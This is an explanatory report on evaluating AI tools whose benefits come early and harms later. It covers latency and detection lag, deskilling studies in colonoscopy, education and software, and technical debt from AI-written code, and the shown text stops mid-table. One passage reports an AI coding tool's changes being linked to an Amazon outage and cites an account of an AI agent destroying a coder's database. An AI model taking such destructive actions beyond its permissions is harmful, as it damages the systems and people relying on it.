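# How organizations can evaluate AI tools whose benefits come at once and whose harms come later

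## What does it mean for a tool's harm to be delayed?

A tool's harm is delayed when it arises, or comes to light, well after the organization has decided whether to keep the tool. Organizations usually judge an AI tool after a trial of a few weeks or months. By then most of the benefits are visible. For example, a letter takes ten minutes to draft instead of thirty. Some harms take longer to appear. Staff may lose a skill they no longer practise, or an office may arrange so much of its work around one vendor's product that leaving becomes expensive.

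The UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) is a good example of early evidence. From the end of September to the end of December 2024, 20,000 staff at twelve public bodies could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. Users estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% would not have wanted to go back to working without it. The evidence came from people who had the tool, through usage data, 7,115 survey responses, feedback forms and five focus groups. The service could not establish how people spent the time they saved. It also found that 63% of users believed their productivity would fall without Copilot, which may reflect how useful the tool was or how much they had already come to depend on it. A survey at the end of three months cannot separate the two. Microsoft nonetheless read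 the trial as proof of a quick, measurable return and converted the minutes into a year of work for 1,130 civil servants, "every year", although nobody had yet observed a full year of use.

Any harms left in a tool after a successful trial will probably be late or hidden, because trials weed out only the tools whose faults show early. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) notes that organizations rarely adopt a system at scale if it looks obviously broken. This is an argument about selection, not a measurement, but it means that a first quarter without visible problems is weaker reassurance than it feels.

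### One deployment on a timeline

Suppose a city housing office gives 50 caseworkers an AI tool that summarizes applications. It runs a three-month trial, likes the result and keeps the tool. The caseworkers gradually stop opening the full files. At the end of month 10, the office begins wrongly refusing families housing because the summaries leave out details that a careful reader would have caught. At the end of month 16, a clerk in the appeals team works out what the overturned refusals have in common.

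*Latency* is the time between first use of a tool and the harm it causes, in this case ten months. *Detection lag* is the time between the harm occurring and someone recognizing it and tracing it to the tool, in this case six months. The *observation window* is the period after use begins during which anyone watches outcomes, in this case three months. The office would have needed a window of sixteen months, the sum of the two delays, to learn of this harm by watching outcomes.

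*Exposure* is how many people, cases or systems have used the tool, and for how long. The office had accumulated 150 caseworker-months of exposure by the end of the trial, 500 when the wrong refusals began and 800 when the clerk made the connection. Faster detection could have prevented at most the last 300. Total exposure can mislead because it combines the number of users with the length of use. Five caseworkers using the tool for thirty months would also total 150 caseworker-months, but they would still have been using it in month 10, when the wrong refusals began. The trial of fifty caseworkers ended after three months.

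These words come from the study of disease, where they are used loosely. The US National Academies' *Evaluation of Latent and Presumptive Periods*, a chapter on respiratory cancer in veterans exposed to herbicides in Vietnam, divides the time from first exposure to detection into the induction period, before the disease process starts, and the true latent period, after it starts. Researchers can seldom observe that start, so they often call the whole span "latency", and a "latency of two years" in a medical source may include the time it took to notice the disease. Two of the chapter's points also apply to tools. Latency in a group is a range, because individuals differ. The time from onset to detection depends on access to care and the quality of screening as well as on biology, so an organization's detection lag is partly its own choice.

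### Late, unnoticed or untraced

"We only found out later" can describe quite different situations, and it matters which one an organization is in.

In the housing office, the harm itself occurred late. Caseworkers still read files properly in month 3, so even a more thorough inspection then would not have found a problem. The office needed either a longer evaluation window or an early indicator, meaning something measurable soon that predicts a late outcome, such as the share of files that caseworkers open in full.

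If the summaries instead left out medical letters from the first week of use, the office wrongly refused families in January, and the appeals took until autumn, latency would be close to zero and nearly all the delay would be detection lag. Someone who compared a hundred January summaries with the original files would have found the problem that month.

A harm can also be visible while nobody connects it to the tool, or while people disagree about the connection. The Financial Times reported that an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 followed changes made by Kiro, the company's own AI coding tool. Amazon blamed "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. In March 2026, after a series of outages on the shopping site, an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend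 of incidents. That reference was removed before the meeting the document was prepared for, according to press accounts collected by Nolan (2026) in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

Nobody disputes that these outages happened. Both accounts of the December outage may be right, since the tool could have made the change and loose permissions could have let it do damage. An organization needs to know whether such outages happen more often with the tool than without it, and it can't learn that from the post-mortem of a single outage.

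People can also misidentify the cause of a delayed harm because they look for causes close to the effect in time and space, according to research cited by Repenning and Sterman (2001) in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*. A manager who sees a machine operator producing defects blames the operator, although the cause may be poor maintenance or training long before. In the housing office, people may likewise blame the caseworker who signed the refusal and overlook the tool, which was bought ten months earlier. It can also be hard to tell cause from effect. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of someone who grows more isolated while using an AI assistant. The assistant may contribute to the isolation, the person may turn to it because of the isolation, or both. Similarly, a team may fall behind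 because it uses a tool heavily, use the tool heavily because it is behind, or both.

It can be hard to tell whether a harm began late or was only noticed late. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed radiation oncology staff in a North American hospital system through their first year with RadPlan, their pseudonym for a commercial system that proposes radiation treatment plans. Early on, planning ran 15% faster and every figure was favourable, so a review at month 3 would have been very positive. A few months in, some clinicians remarked that their instincts felt duller. By month 9, at least three dosimetrists, the staff who work out the radiation dose plans, reported becoming slower at planning by hand. But these dates come from interviews, workshops and one informal exercise, so they show when people noticed a decline, and some of it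 may have begun earlier. Participants also recalled near-misses that they had never before connected with fading skill.

### Where the delay comes from

Small harms can accumulate. If an analyst accepts one needlessly complicated AI-written formula a day, after a year nobody can check the workbook. Repenning and Sterman model this by treating an organization's capability as a stock, like water in a tank, that drains slowly when people stop maintaining it. They call the resulting pattern "better-before-worse". For example, a supervisor who skips preventive maintenance gets a "grace period" of higher output before the machines begin to fail.

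Their model also suggests how a trial could overstate a tool's benefit. In their example, managers press for more output and see it rise by the equivalent of six hours per worker per week. Two of those hours come from harder work and four from time that workers quietly take from training and improvement, so the managers credit their policy with three times its real effect. A trial of an AI tool could mislead in the same way. If part of the time saved is time that people used to spend understanding the file, the trial counts a later harm as a present gain. But repeated use alone doesn't prove harm. Li and colleagues argue in a position paper that it can also strengthen learning, and that anyone alleging harm must name the bad outcome and examine its relationship to the tool.

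A hidden defect, by contrast, does not grow over time. It causes harm only when something triggers it, as when AI-written payroll code runs perfectly until the tax year ends. The flaw is present from the first day, but a trial will observe the harm only if it includes the day of the trigger. The Copilot trial ran from October to December, so it did not include a British financial year-end. A reviewer can sometimes catch such a flaw beforehand. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a firm that sells code review, told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the underlying system and would have brought down the company's live database.

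Harm can also be delayed because people don't notice they have lost an ability until they need it. For example, a hospital's planners might discover in the week of a system failure that they can no longer keep up by hand. One dosimetrist raised this scenario with Ehsan and colleagues, beginning, "If RadPlan goes dark for a week". While the tool works, reports don't show *unassisted performance*, meaning how well people do the task without the tool, however far it has fallen. An organization can find the loss sooner by deliberately taking the tool away for a short time, though this reduces output somewhat.

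Finally, the harm may fall on someone outside the team that benefits. For example, a junior developer finishes a feature in half the time with an AI assistant, and a senior engineer on another team spends part of the next month repairing it. Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by Fastly, a cloud company, in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of juniors. These figures reflect people's impressions, and the gap may partly reflect that seniors ship more AI-written code. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) describes the general problem that organizations have little means of seeing whether a tool creates value or moves the burden to another part of the workflow. INSEAD Knowledge's *Have You Really Counted the Costs of GenAI?* recommends that leaders consider both short-term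 and long-term costs and benefits, for individuals and for the collective. Harm that has moved to another team may be immediate for that team and delayed only for the manager who approved the tool, who could learn of it sooner by asking the other team at month 3.

### A tool that breaks even in month 36

A small calculation shows how much can hang on what happens after a trial. A tool yields a benefit of 10 units a month from the start. From month 13 it also costs 15 units a month. A three-month pilot shows +30. The running total climbs to +120 at the end of month 12, then falls by 5 a month and returns to zero at the end of month 36. (After *t* months the total is 10*t* up to month 12, and 180 − 5*t* from then on.)

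Anyone who extends the pilot's line to three years expects a total of +360, but the actual total is zero. Checking the running total later does not help much either, because it stays positive for almost two years after the tool begins to lose money. At the end of month 30 it is +30, the same as in the pilot. The monthly figure turns negative immediately in month 13, provided someone has noticed the new cost and counted it against the tool.

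Late harm alone is not a reason to refuse the tool. If the cost exists only while the organization uses the tool, as when a vendor raises its price after a year, the organization does best to adopt it, collect +120 and stop using it at the end of month 12.

That plan fails if the cost continues after the organization drops the tool. The National Academies chapter describes a chemical version of the problem. Dioxin, the contaminant of most concern in the Vietnam herbicides, has an average half-life in the human body of about 7.5 years, so organs remain exposed, and disease can begin, long after contact has ended. AI-written code likewise stays in a company's systems when the licence runs out. Suppose each month of use leaves behind a repair bill of 15 that falls due twelve months later. Or suppose the first year does lasting damage that costs 15 a month whatever the organization does next.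 For as long as the organization keeps the tool, both cases produce exactly the same running total as before. They part ways when it leaves at the end of month 12:

| What happens to the cost | Total at month 12 | Total at month 24 | Total at month 36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool dropped; cost depends on current use and never starts | +120 | +120 | +120 |
| Tool dropped; each past month of use brings one bill of 15, a year later | +120 | −60 | −60 |
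| Tool dropped; lasting damage costs 15 a month without end | +120 | −60 | −240 |
| Tool kept | +120 | +60 | 0 |

With the deferred repair bills, every month of use eventually produces a net loss of 5 units, including the months of the pilot. An organization that stopped after three months would be 30 units ahead, but it would pay 45 during months 13 to 15 and finish at −15. With lasting damage, leaving at month 12 is worse than staying, because the organization gives up the benefit without reducing the harm. If it leaves, its total falls to zero in month 20 instead of month 36.

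Real benefits and costs are less steady than these and are rarely measured in the same unit, but the organization's position at month 3 is realistic. Its total of +30 would be the same whether a late cost starts in month 13, starts in year five, or never comes. What else can the organization find out by month 3, and what should it do about the tool based on that?

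## Does working with AI weaken people's own skills?

The dosimetrists who felt slower at planning by hand after months with RadPlan were describing *deskilling*, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Researchers can test for it by taking an AI tool away and measuring unassisted performance. Some have found that people then do worse than they did before they started using the tool, or worse than people who never had it. Others have found no loss, and a few have found a gain. The results differ partly because the studies cover different people. Experienced staff can lose an ability they already have, whereas learners may never acquire it because the tool does the exercises for them.

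### Two colonoscopy studies that disagree

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor trained in the procedure) searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. Endoscopists with higher rates protect their patients better against cancer. AI tools analyse the video live and mark spots that look like polyps, a broader group of growths that includes adenomas.

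Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 for a randomized trial. The AI switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the centres' records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before and after the tool arrived. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average, found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures without AI (226 of 795) before the tool arrived and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards.

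The AI may not have caused all of this fall, or any of it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take other patients off the waiting list. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that a heavier workload could lower detection. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

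The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The rate fell most at the two centres where it started highest, and unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average even when nothing has changed.

After the tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures on days with AI and 22.4% on days without it, which looks like a benefit. But both rates are lower than the 28.4% from before the tool arrived, although the drop to 25.3% could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier randomized trials may likewise come from a weakened comparison group, because the doctors working without AI used it on other days. That would be a serious problem for any organization that evaluates a tool by comparing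 its users' assisted and unassisted work. However, if the waiting-list patients had fewer adenomas, both rates would have fallen without any loss of skill.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) planned in advance to remove the tool. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

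| | Poland | Norway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Records from before and after AI arrived | Planned phases: before, during and after AI use |
| When doctors worked unassisted | On days without AI, while using it on other days | After the AI had gone |
| What counts as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced endoscopists, unassisted | 28.4% → 22.4% | 28.3% → 27.2% |
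| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Less experienced endoscopists, unassisted | None took part | 31.9% → 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | – | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

These odds ratios compare the odds of a find after the AI with the odds before it, so 1 means no change. The interval gives the values that fit the data reasonably well. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, so a loss that large is unlikely to have happened in Norway. But the two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, which would be a fall of roughly two to five percentage points from a starting rate of about 28%. A real loss of that size would fit both studies, so the Norwegian finding of "no significant change" does not rule it out.

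The rise among the less experienced doctors doesn't show lasting improvement either. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase, and these three had the lowest detection rates in the first phase. If all seven had repeated their first-phase rates, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%, because the doctors with higher rates did a larger share of the procedures in the last phase.

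Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors lose some skill only while they still use the AI on other days, and recover it once the AI is removed. In their study, the typical last-phase procedure by an experienced doctor took place about four months after the typical procedure with AI, so a dip lasting a few weeks would barely change the average. The Polish doctors may also have become worse only at finding small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure in Poland, but there were so few that the data are also consistent with a fall by half.

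Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors kept their skills because they never came to rely on the tool. Their detection rate with AI was 26.7%, no better than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked using it. The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while the AI was on, then returned to about its old level without it.

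Changes in the mix of patients could also explain the disagreement. In the first two phases in Norway, endoscopists found a polyp of 5 mm or more in 56% of patients who came for follow-up of earlier polyps or cancer, but in 30% of those who came with symptoms. The Polish researchers did not know why more than a third of their patients had come, so they could not fully check whether the mix had changed.

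A Japanese study is closer in design to the Polish one because doctors worked with and without AI over the same period. Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), analysed 4,712 procedures over three years at a hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection rates without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high rates continued to improve. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors can improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

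An organization that relies on a summary of this research may see only the alarming result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review from October, cites the Polish study as the only direct evidence on skill loss, although the Japanese and Norwegian results were already out. It does treat the Polish finding cautiously, as a signal that needs testing. Together, the three studies suggest that a large and lasting loss among experienced endoscopists is unlikely, but that a small loss, or one that lasts only as long as they use the tool, is still quite possible.

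### Learners who practise with AI

Experiments with learners can give much clearer evidence, because researchers can assign the tool at random. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. After a mathematics lesson, some students practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers. All the students then sat an exam on similar problems without any help.

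Compared with students who had only notes and textbooks, GPT Base users scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower in the exam. GPT Tutor users scored 127% higher in practice but about the same in the exam, so even the better tool produced no extra learning that the exam could detect. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT Base users thought they had learned as much as everyone else, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the loss.

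*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar effect in software developers. In the trial, 52 mostly junior developers had 35 minutes to build two features with a programming library they did not know. Some had an AI assistant that could write the code for them. On a quiz shortly afterwards, developers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, called this "17% lower" in its January 2026 account of the trial, but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score. It was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The developers with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, which may have been due to chance, so there was hardly any early benefit to weigh against the loss.

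*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that recruited 1,222 people online, 1,058 of whom were included in the analysis. In the first experiment, participants solved twelve fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On three further problems, people who had used the assistant got 57% right, while people who had worked alone throughout got 74%.

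That comparison was not quite fair. The researchers had dropped participants who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the group without AI had probably lost more of its weakest members. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened everyone beforehand with three easy problems and no AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with the AI group getting 71% right and the group without AI 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group got 76% right and the group without AI 89%.

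Some of these people may have been less willing to try, rather than less able. They could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right. In the reading experiment, people who had lost the assistant skipped 8% of the final problems, compared with 1% for the others. In the improved fractions experiment, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. For an employer, a loss of persistence may matter as much as a loss of skill, but it probably calls for a different remedy.

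### Evidence that people learn from AI

Other trials suggest the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave some students an AI assistant during a study session and then tested everyone without it. Students who studied without AI improved by 1.02 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores vary), and those given access to AI improved by about a quarter more. A smaller advantage remained a week later. However, students given AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could have raised their scores.

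The most important contrary evidence is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during chats. New and less skilled agents benefited most, and they kept gains during outages, when the assistant gave no suggestions. Outages are a useful natural test because they remove the tool while people are doing their real jobs. The agents had apparently learned something from the suggestions that they could use on their own. This is encouraging for tools that pass on the habits of skilled colleagues, but an outage tests whether agents can keep serving customers and may not test whether they can handle a problem nobody has seen before.

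### Answers, hints and explanations

What people used the AI for helps explain why these results differ. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the gains were concentrated among students who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. In the developer trial, the twelve people who relied on the AI to write or fix their code averaged below 40% on the quiz. Another twelve, who asked it about concepts or had it explain the code, were in groups that averaged 65% or more. In the second fractions experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems on their own, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI.

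The three trials do not establish that asking for explanations protects people's skills, because participants chose how to use the AI, and more capable or more motivated people may choose differently. In the fractions experiment, for example, people who had the assistant but reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the group that never had it. The unused assistant is unlikely to have caused that difference, so these people were probably better or more determined to begin with, although their scores on the three easy screening problems did not show it.

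The school trial is stronger evidence because Bastani and colleagues assigned the guided and unrestricted chatbots at random. But the chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in their willingness to give answers. The researchers had given GPT Tutor the correct solutions, while GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, so its users often copied mistakes. Wrong answers cannot be the whole explanation, though, because in Liu and colleagues' experiments the assistant had the right answers and people still did worse afterwards.

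Researchers can also test the effect of use by varying the price of help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles and could pay for AI help at a randomly assigned high or low price. People with cheap help asked for more of it and improved less. Their average reward rate rose by 1.32 between the first phase and the last, compared with 1.66 for people with expensive help and 1.95 for people with no AI. This order is consistent with heavier use reducing learning, but the evidence is weak because the difference between cheap help and no AI passed only a lenient statistical test.

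The best current explanation is that people keep or build the skills they still practise while using the tool. A developer who asks why a piece of code works still has to think about it, and a support agent who reads a suggested reply sees an example of good work before deciding whether to send it, whereas a student who copies an answer practises only copying. This explanation would also fit the colonoscopy results, since a tool that marks polyps takes over part of the search but leaves the doctor to judge and remove what it finds. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI.

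An organization can apply this before buying a tool by listing what its staff will stop doing themselves. A legal team that uses AI to draft routine letters will get less practice at drafting, while one that uses it to decide which contract clauses deserve attention will get less practice at noticing problems, which is probably the skill it needs more. Settings that encourage hints and explanations may help learners, but people on a deadline have good reason to ask for the answer. In the second fractions experiment, where participants could use the assistant however they liked, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers.

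### From ten minutes to ten years

None of these experiments shows what happens to someone who uses AI every working day for years. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of 10 to 15 minutes and do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Simple extrapolation leads to the absurd conclusion that someone who began at 77% and lost another 6 percentage points every session would be unable to solve any fractions after thirteen sessions.

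A short experiment with learners mostly measures the effect of missed practice. The people without AI had just solved a dozen problems themselves, while many of the others had watched an assistant do it. Missing one practice session does little harm to someone who gets plenty of practice elsewhere. But a junior employee whose whole job is practice of this kind could be harmed a great deal if AI does all of the work. The effect of repeated use might also shrink over time, as people learn which tasks they can safely hand over and which they need to understand.

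The longer studies have a different gap. The Polish endoscopists had practised for decades before they used AI, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. We can learn little from their results about a doctor who trains with AI from the first day. Without AI, that doctor would have to learn to work unassisted for the first time. A hospital could therefore find no decline in its current staff's skills and still have few people who can do the job unaided after fifteen years of retirements.

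The tools also change during such a period. GPT Base got about half of the school's practice problems wrong in 2023, and a current model would get nearly all of them right. Better answers remove the harm from copying mistakes but give students less reason to check anything. A result from an older tool can therefore overstate the harm from copied mistakes and understate the harm from not checking.

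### When a lost skill costs nothing

Losing a skill does not matter much if the tool is always available and does the job better. Few offices, for example, would test whether their accountants can still do long division. In practice, the harm depends on how often people will have to work without the tool and how much worse they will do without it.

This can be put as a simple calculation. Let *U* be people's success rate before they had the tool, *T* their rate with it, and *V* their rate without it once they have become used to it. If the tool is available for a share *a* of the work, their average rate is *aT* + (1 − *a*)*V*. When *T* is higher than *V*, the organization comes out ahead if

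*a* > (*U* − *V*) / (*T* − *V*).

The US Veterans Health Administration measured two of these numbers in a large trial, which gave AI devices to 42 randomly chosen facilities. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the adenoma detection rate at these facilities rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while it fell slightly at 97 facilities without the devices. If these endoscopists also became 6 percentage points worse without AI, as in Poland, they would find adenomas in only 44.7% of unassisted procedures. The devices would still raise the average detection rate as long as doctors had them for more than 59% of procedures. If every room had a device and breakdowns were rare, the loss of skill would barely lower the average. The health service has since decided to buy devices for all its facilities.

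The Polish figures lead to the opposite conclusion. The rate with AI (25.3%) was lower than the old rate without it (28.4%), so even a tool that never failed would leave patients worse off. Changes in workload or patient mix may explain that result, but the comparison shows why an organization needs all three numbers. *U* is the easiest to lose, because nobody can measure it properly once everyone has started using the tool. Measuring *V* requires planning some work without the tool.

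The calculation also leaves out people's need for their own skill while the tool is running, not just when it breaks down. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, included an unusually large number of AI errors, and measured reliance in the moment rather than a lasting loss of skill. Still, if readers also lost the ability to find such cancers alone, they would be even less likely to catch what the AI missed.

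The tool may still be a good choice overall. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, also described by Sánchez, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI. The trial measured doctors and AI together, so its result includes any cancers the doctors missed by relying too much on the AI. Patients are better off with the tool as long as the AI and the doctors remain as good as they were in the trial.

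Some skills also matter because other skills depend on them. Liu and colleagues point out that students need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even though calculators can do fractions. Similarly, a company may let AI write all its routine code and still need developers who can find the error when that code fails. In Anthropic's trial, the developers with AI fell furthest behind at finding errors.

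## Does AI-written code cost more later than it saves at first?

It can, but nobody has measured the early savings and the later costs in the same projects for long enough to say how often. Several studies of open-source software found that code became markedly more complex after a project adopted an AI coding tool, and complex code usually takes longer to change. However, in a randomized experiment, developers were not detectably slower at extending code that other people had written with AI.

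### How a shortcut becomes a cost

Programmers call this kind of cost technical debt. According to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the term in 1992, comparing code that is not quite right to a loan on which a team pays interest with every later change. The principal is the work of fixing the code, and the interest is the extra time people spend working around it until someone fixes it.

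Suppose a developer saves two hours by copying a pricing rule into five files instead of writing it once and sharing it. Each time the price changes, someone needs an extra 15 minutes to find and edit all five copies, so the saving is gone after eight changes. If the company withdraws the product after three changes, the shortcut was worth taking. If the price changes every week, the extra work exceeds the time saved after about two months.

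AI can add to this debt by writing worse code than people do, or by writing equally good code faster than anyone can review and tidy it, which leaves the team with much more code to look after. Some of the debt may also be outside the code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* cites Storey's argument that generative AI shifts debt partly into a team's weaker understanding of its own system and partly into missing records of why people built it that way. Developers who learn less while using AI would further weaken their team's understanding.

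### Speed and complexity after adopting Cursor

The most detailed evidence comes from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 that had not. Cursor is a code editor whose AI assistant can change many files at once and run commands. The comparison projects used the same main programming language as the adopters and had developed similarly over the previous six months.

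Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. If complexity rises by 50% in the projects with Cursor and by 10% in similar projects over the same months, the researchers attribute only the difference to Cursor. Projects adopted Cursor in different months, so one that adopted it in March 2025 could, until then, serve as a comparison for one that had adopted it the previous September. The researchers used all the months without Cursor to estimate how each adopter would have developed without it, then compared that estimate with what happened.

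This method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Cursor. The researchers' tests detected no difference between the groups' trends before adoption. But a team might adopt Cursor just as it begins a big new feature, and the method would then wrongly attribute some of the extra code to Cursor.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. Over the whole period, they added 29% more lines on average, with no clear change in the number of commits (saved sets of changes). Warnings from static analysis (software that scans code for suspicious patterns without running it) rose by 30%. Code complexity (an estimate of how hard the code is for a person to follow) rose by 42%, and neither measure came back down.

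He and colleagues used a second model to test whether the added complexity caused the slowdown. They found that projects with more warnings or more complex code went on to add fewer lines the next month, but the effect was too small to explain the whole slowdown. Complexity would have had to rise by roughly three times its starting level, or warnings by roughly five times, to cancel Cursor's speed gain. By the same coefficients, the observed 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines a project adds by about 22%, which is substantial but not enough to cancel a threefold gain.

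He and colleagues think many developers stopped using Cursor once the novelty wore off and they ran into its limits. In months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings, projects kept adding more code than expected. This is weak support, since those are also months when somebody was working on the project. If the explanation is right, the teams that stopped using Cursor lost the benefit but still had the complicated code.

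The second model also separates the two ways of adding debt by adjusting for the growth of the codebase. After this adjustment, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, so most of the extra warnings probably came from there being more code. Complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable projects, so the code seems to have become harder to follow as well as longer.

Most of these projects were small, and half had three contributors or fewer. A company with compulsory code review might catch more problems or keep using the tool for longer. The researchers inferred adoption from a settings file, which might be there only because one person tried Cursor once. Both groups may have used other AI tools, so the results compare Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, not with work done without AI. Warnings and complexity rose more where Cursor's users wrote most of the code, which makes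 it more likely that Cursor caused the rise. But the projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and the tools have since changed a great deal.

### Projects that adopted coding agents

A coding agent takes a task and returns a complete change, usually as a *pull request*, a proposal that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same method to projects that began accepting pull requests from agents, mostly in mid-2025. They separated projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent from those that already used an AI code editor.

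| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projects | 806 | 401 | 117 |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | −6% (could be chance) |
| Commits per month | +3% (could be chance) | +36% | +3% (could be chance) |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (could be chance) |
| Code complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

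Projects that adopted the agent as their first AI tool were still adding far more code than expected six months later. So the early gain does not always vanish in two months, even when complexity rises about as much as it did with Cursor.

Projects that already had an AI editor did much worse. They sped up briefly, and by the sixth month they were adding about 61% fewer lines than expected. But this group was small, and its code was already unusually complex two months before the agents arrived, so the agents can't have caused all of the difference.

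*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits the same projects by whether they kept written instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards, alongside the code. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53% without such instructions and by 27% with them. The instructions may not have caused the difference. Projects that had them were larger and more popular, their developers may have been more careful in general, and some may have written the instructions only after adopting agents.

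Instruction files for AI agents can also create technical debt. In a separate sample of company projects, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that developers never revised 74% of these files after adding them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested what agents do when a file contains an outdated line. The agents almost always ran an obsolete test command, then recovered and continued the task. A manager who checked only whether agents finished their tasks would miss this wasted work, which deleting one line would have prevented.

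### What happens to AI-written code after its release

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) followed individual flaws instead of whole projects. They collected 302,600 commits labelled as the work of five AI coding assistants, from 6,299 open-source projects, and scanned the code before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Nearly nine in ten issues were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but rarely break it.

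Of the issues that the researchers could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share depended surprisingly little on age:

| Time since the AI introduced the issue | Issues traced | Still present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
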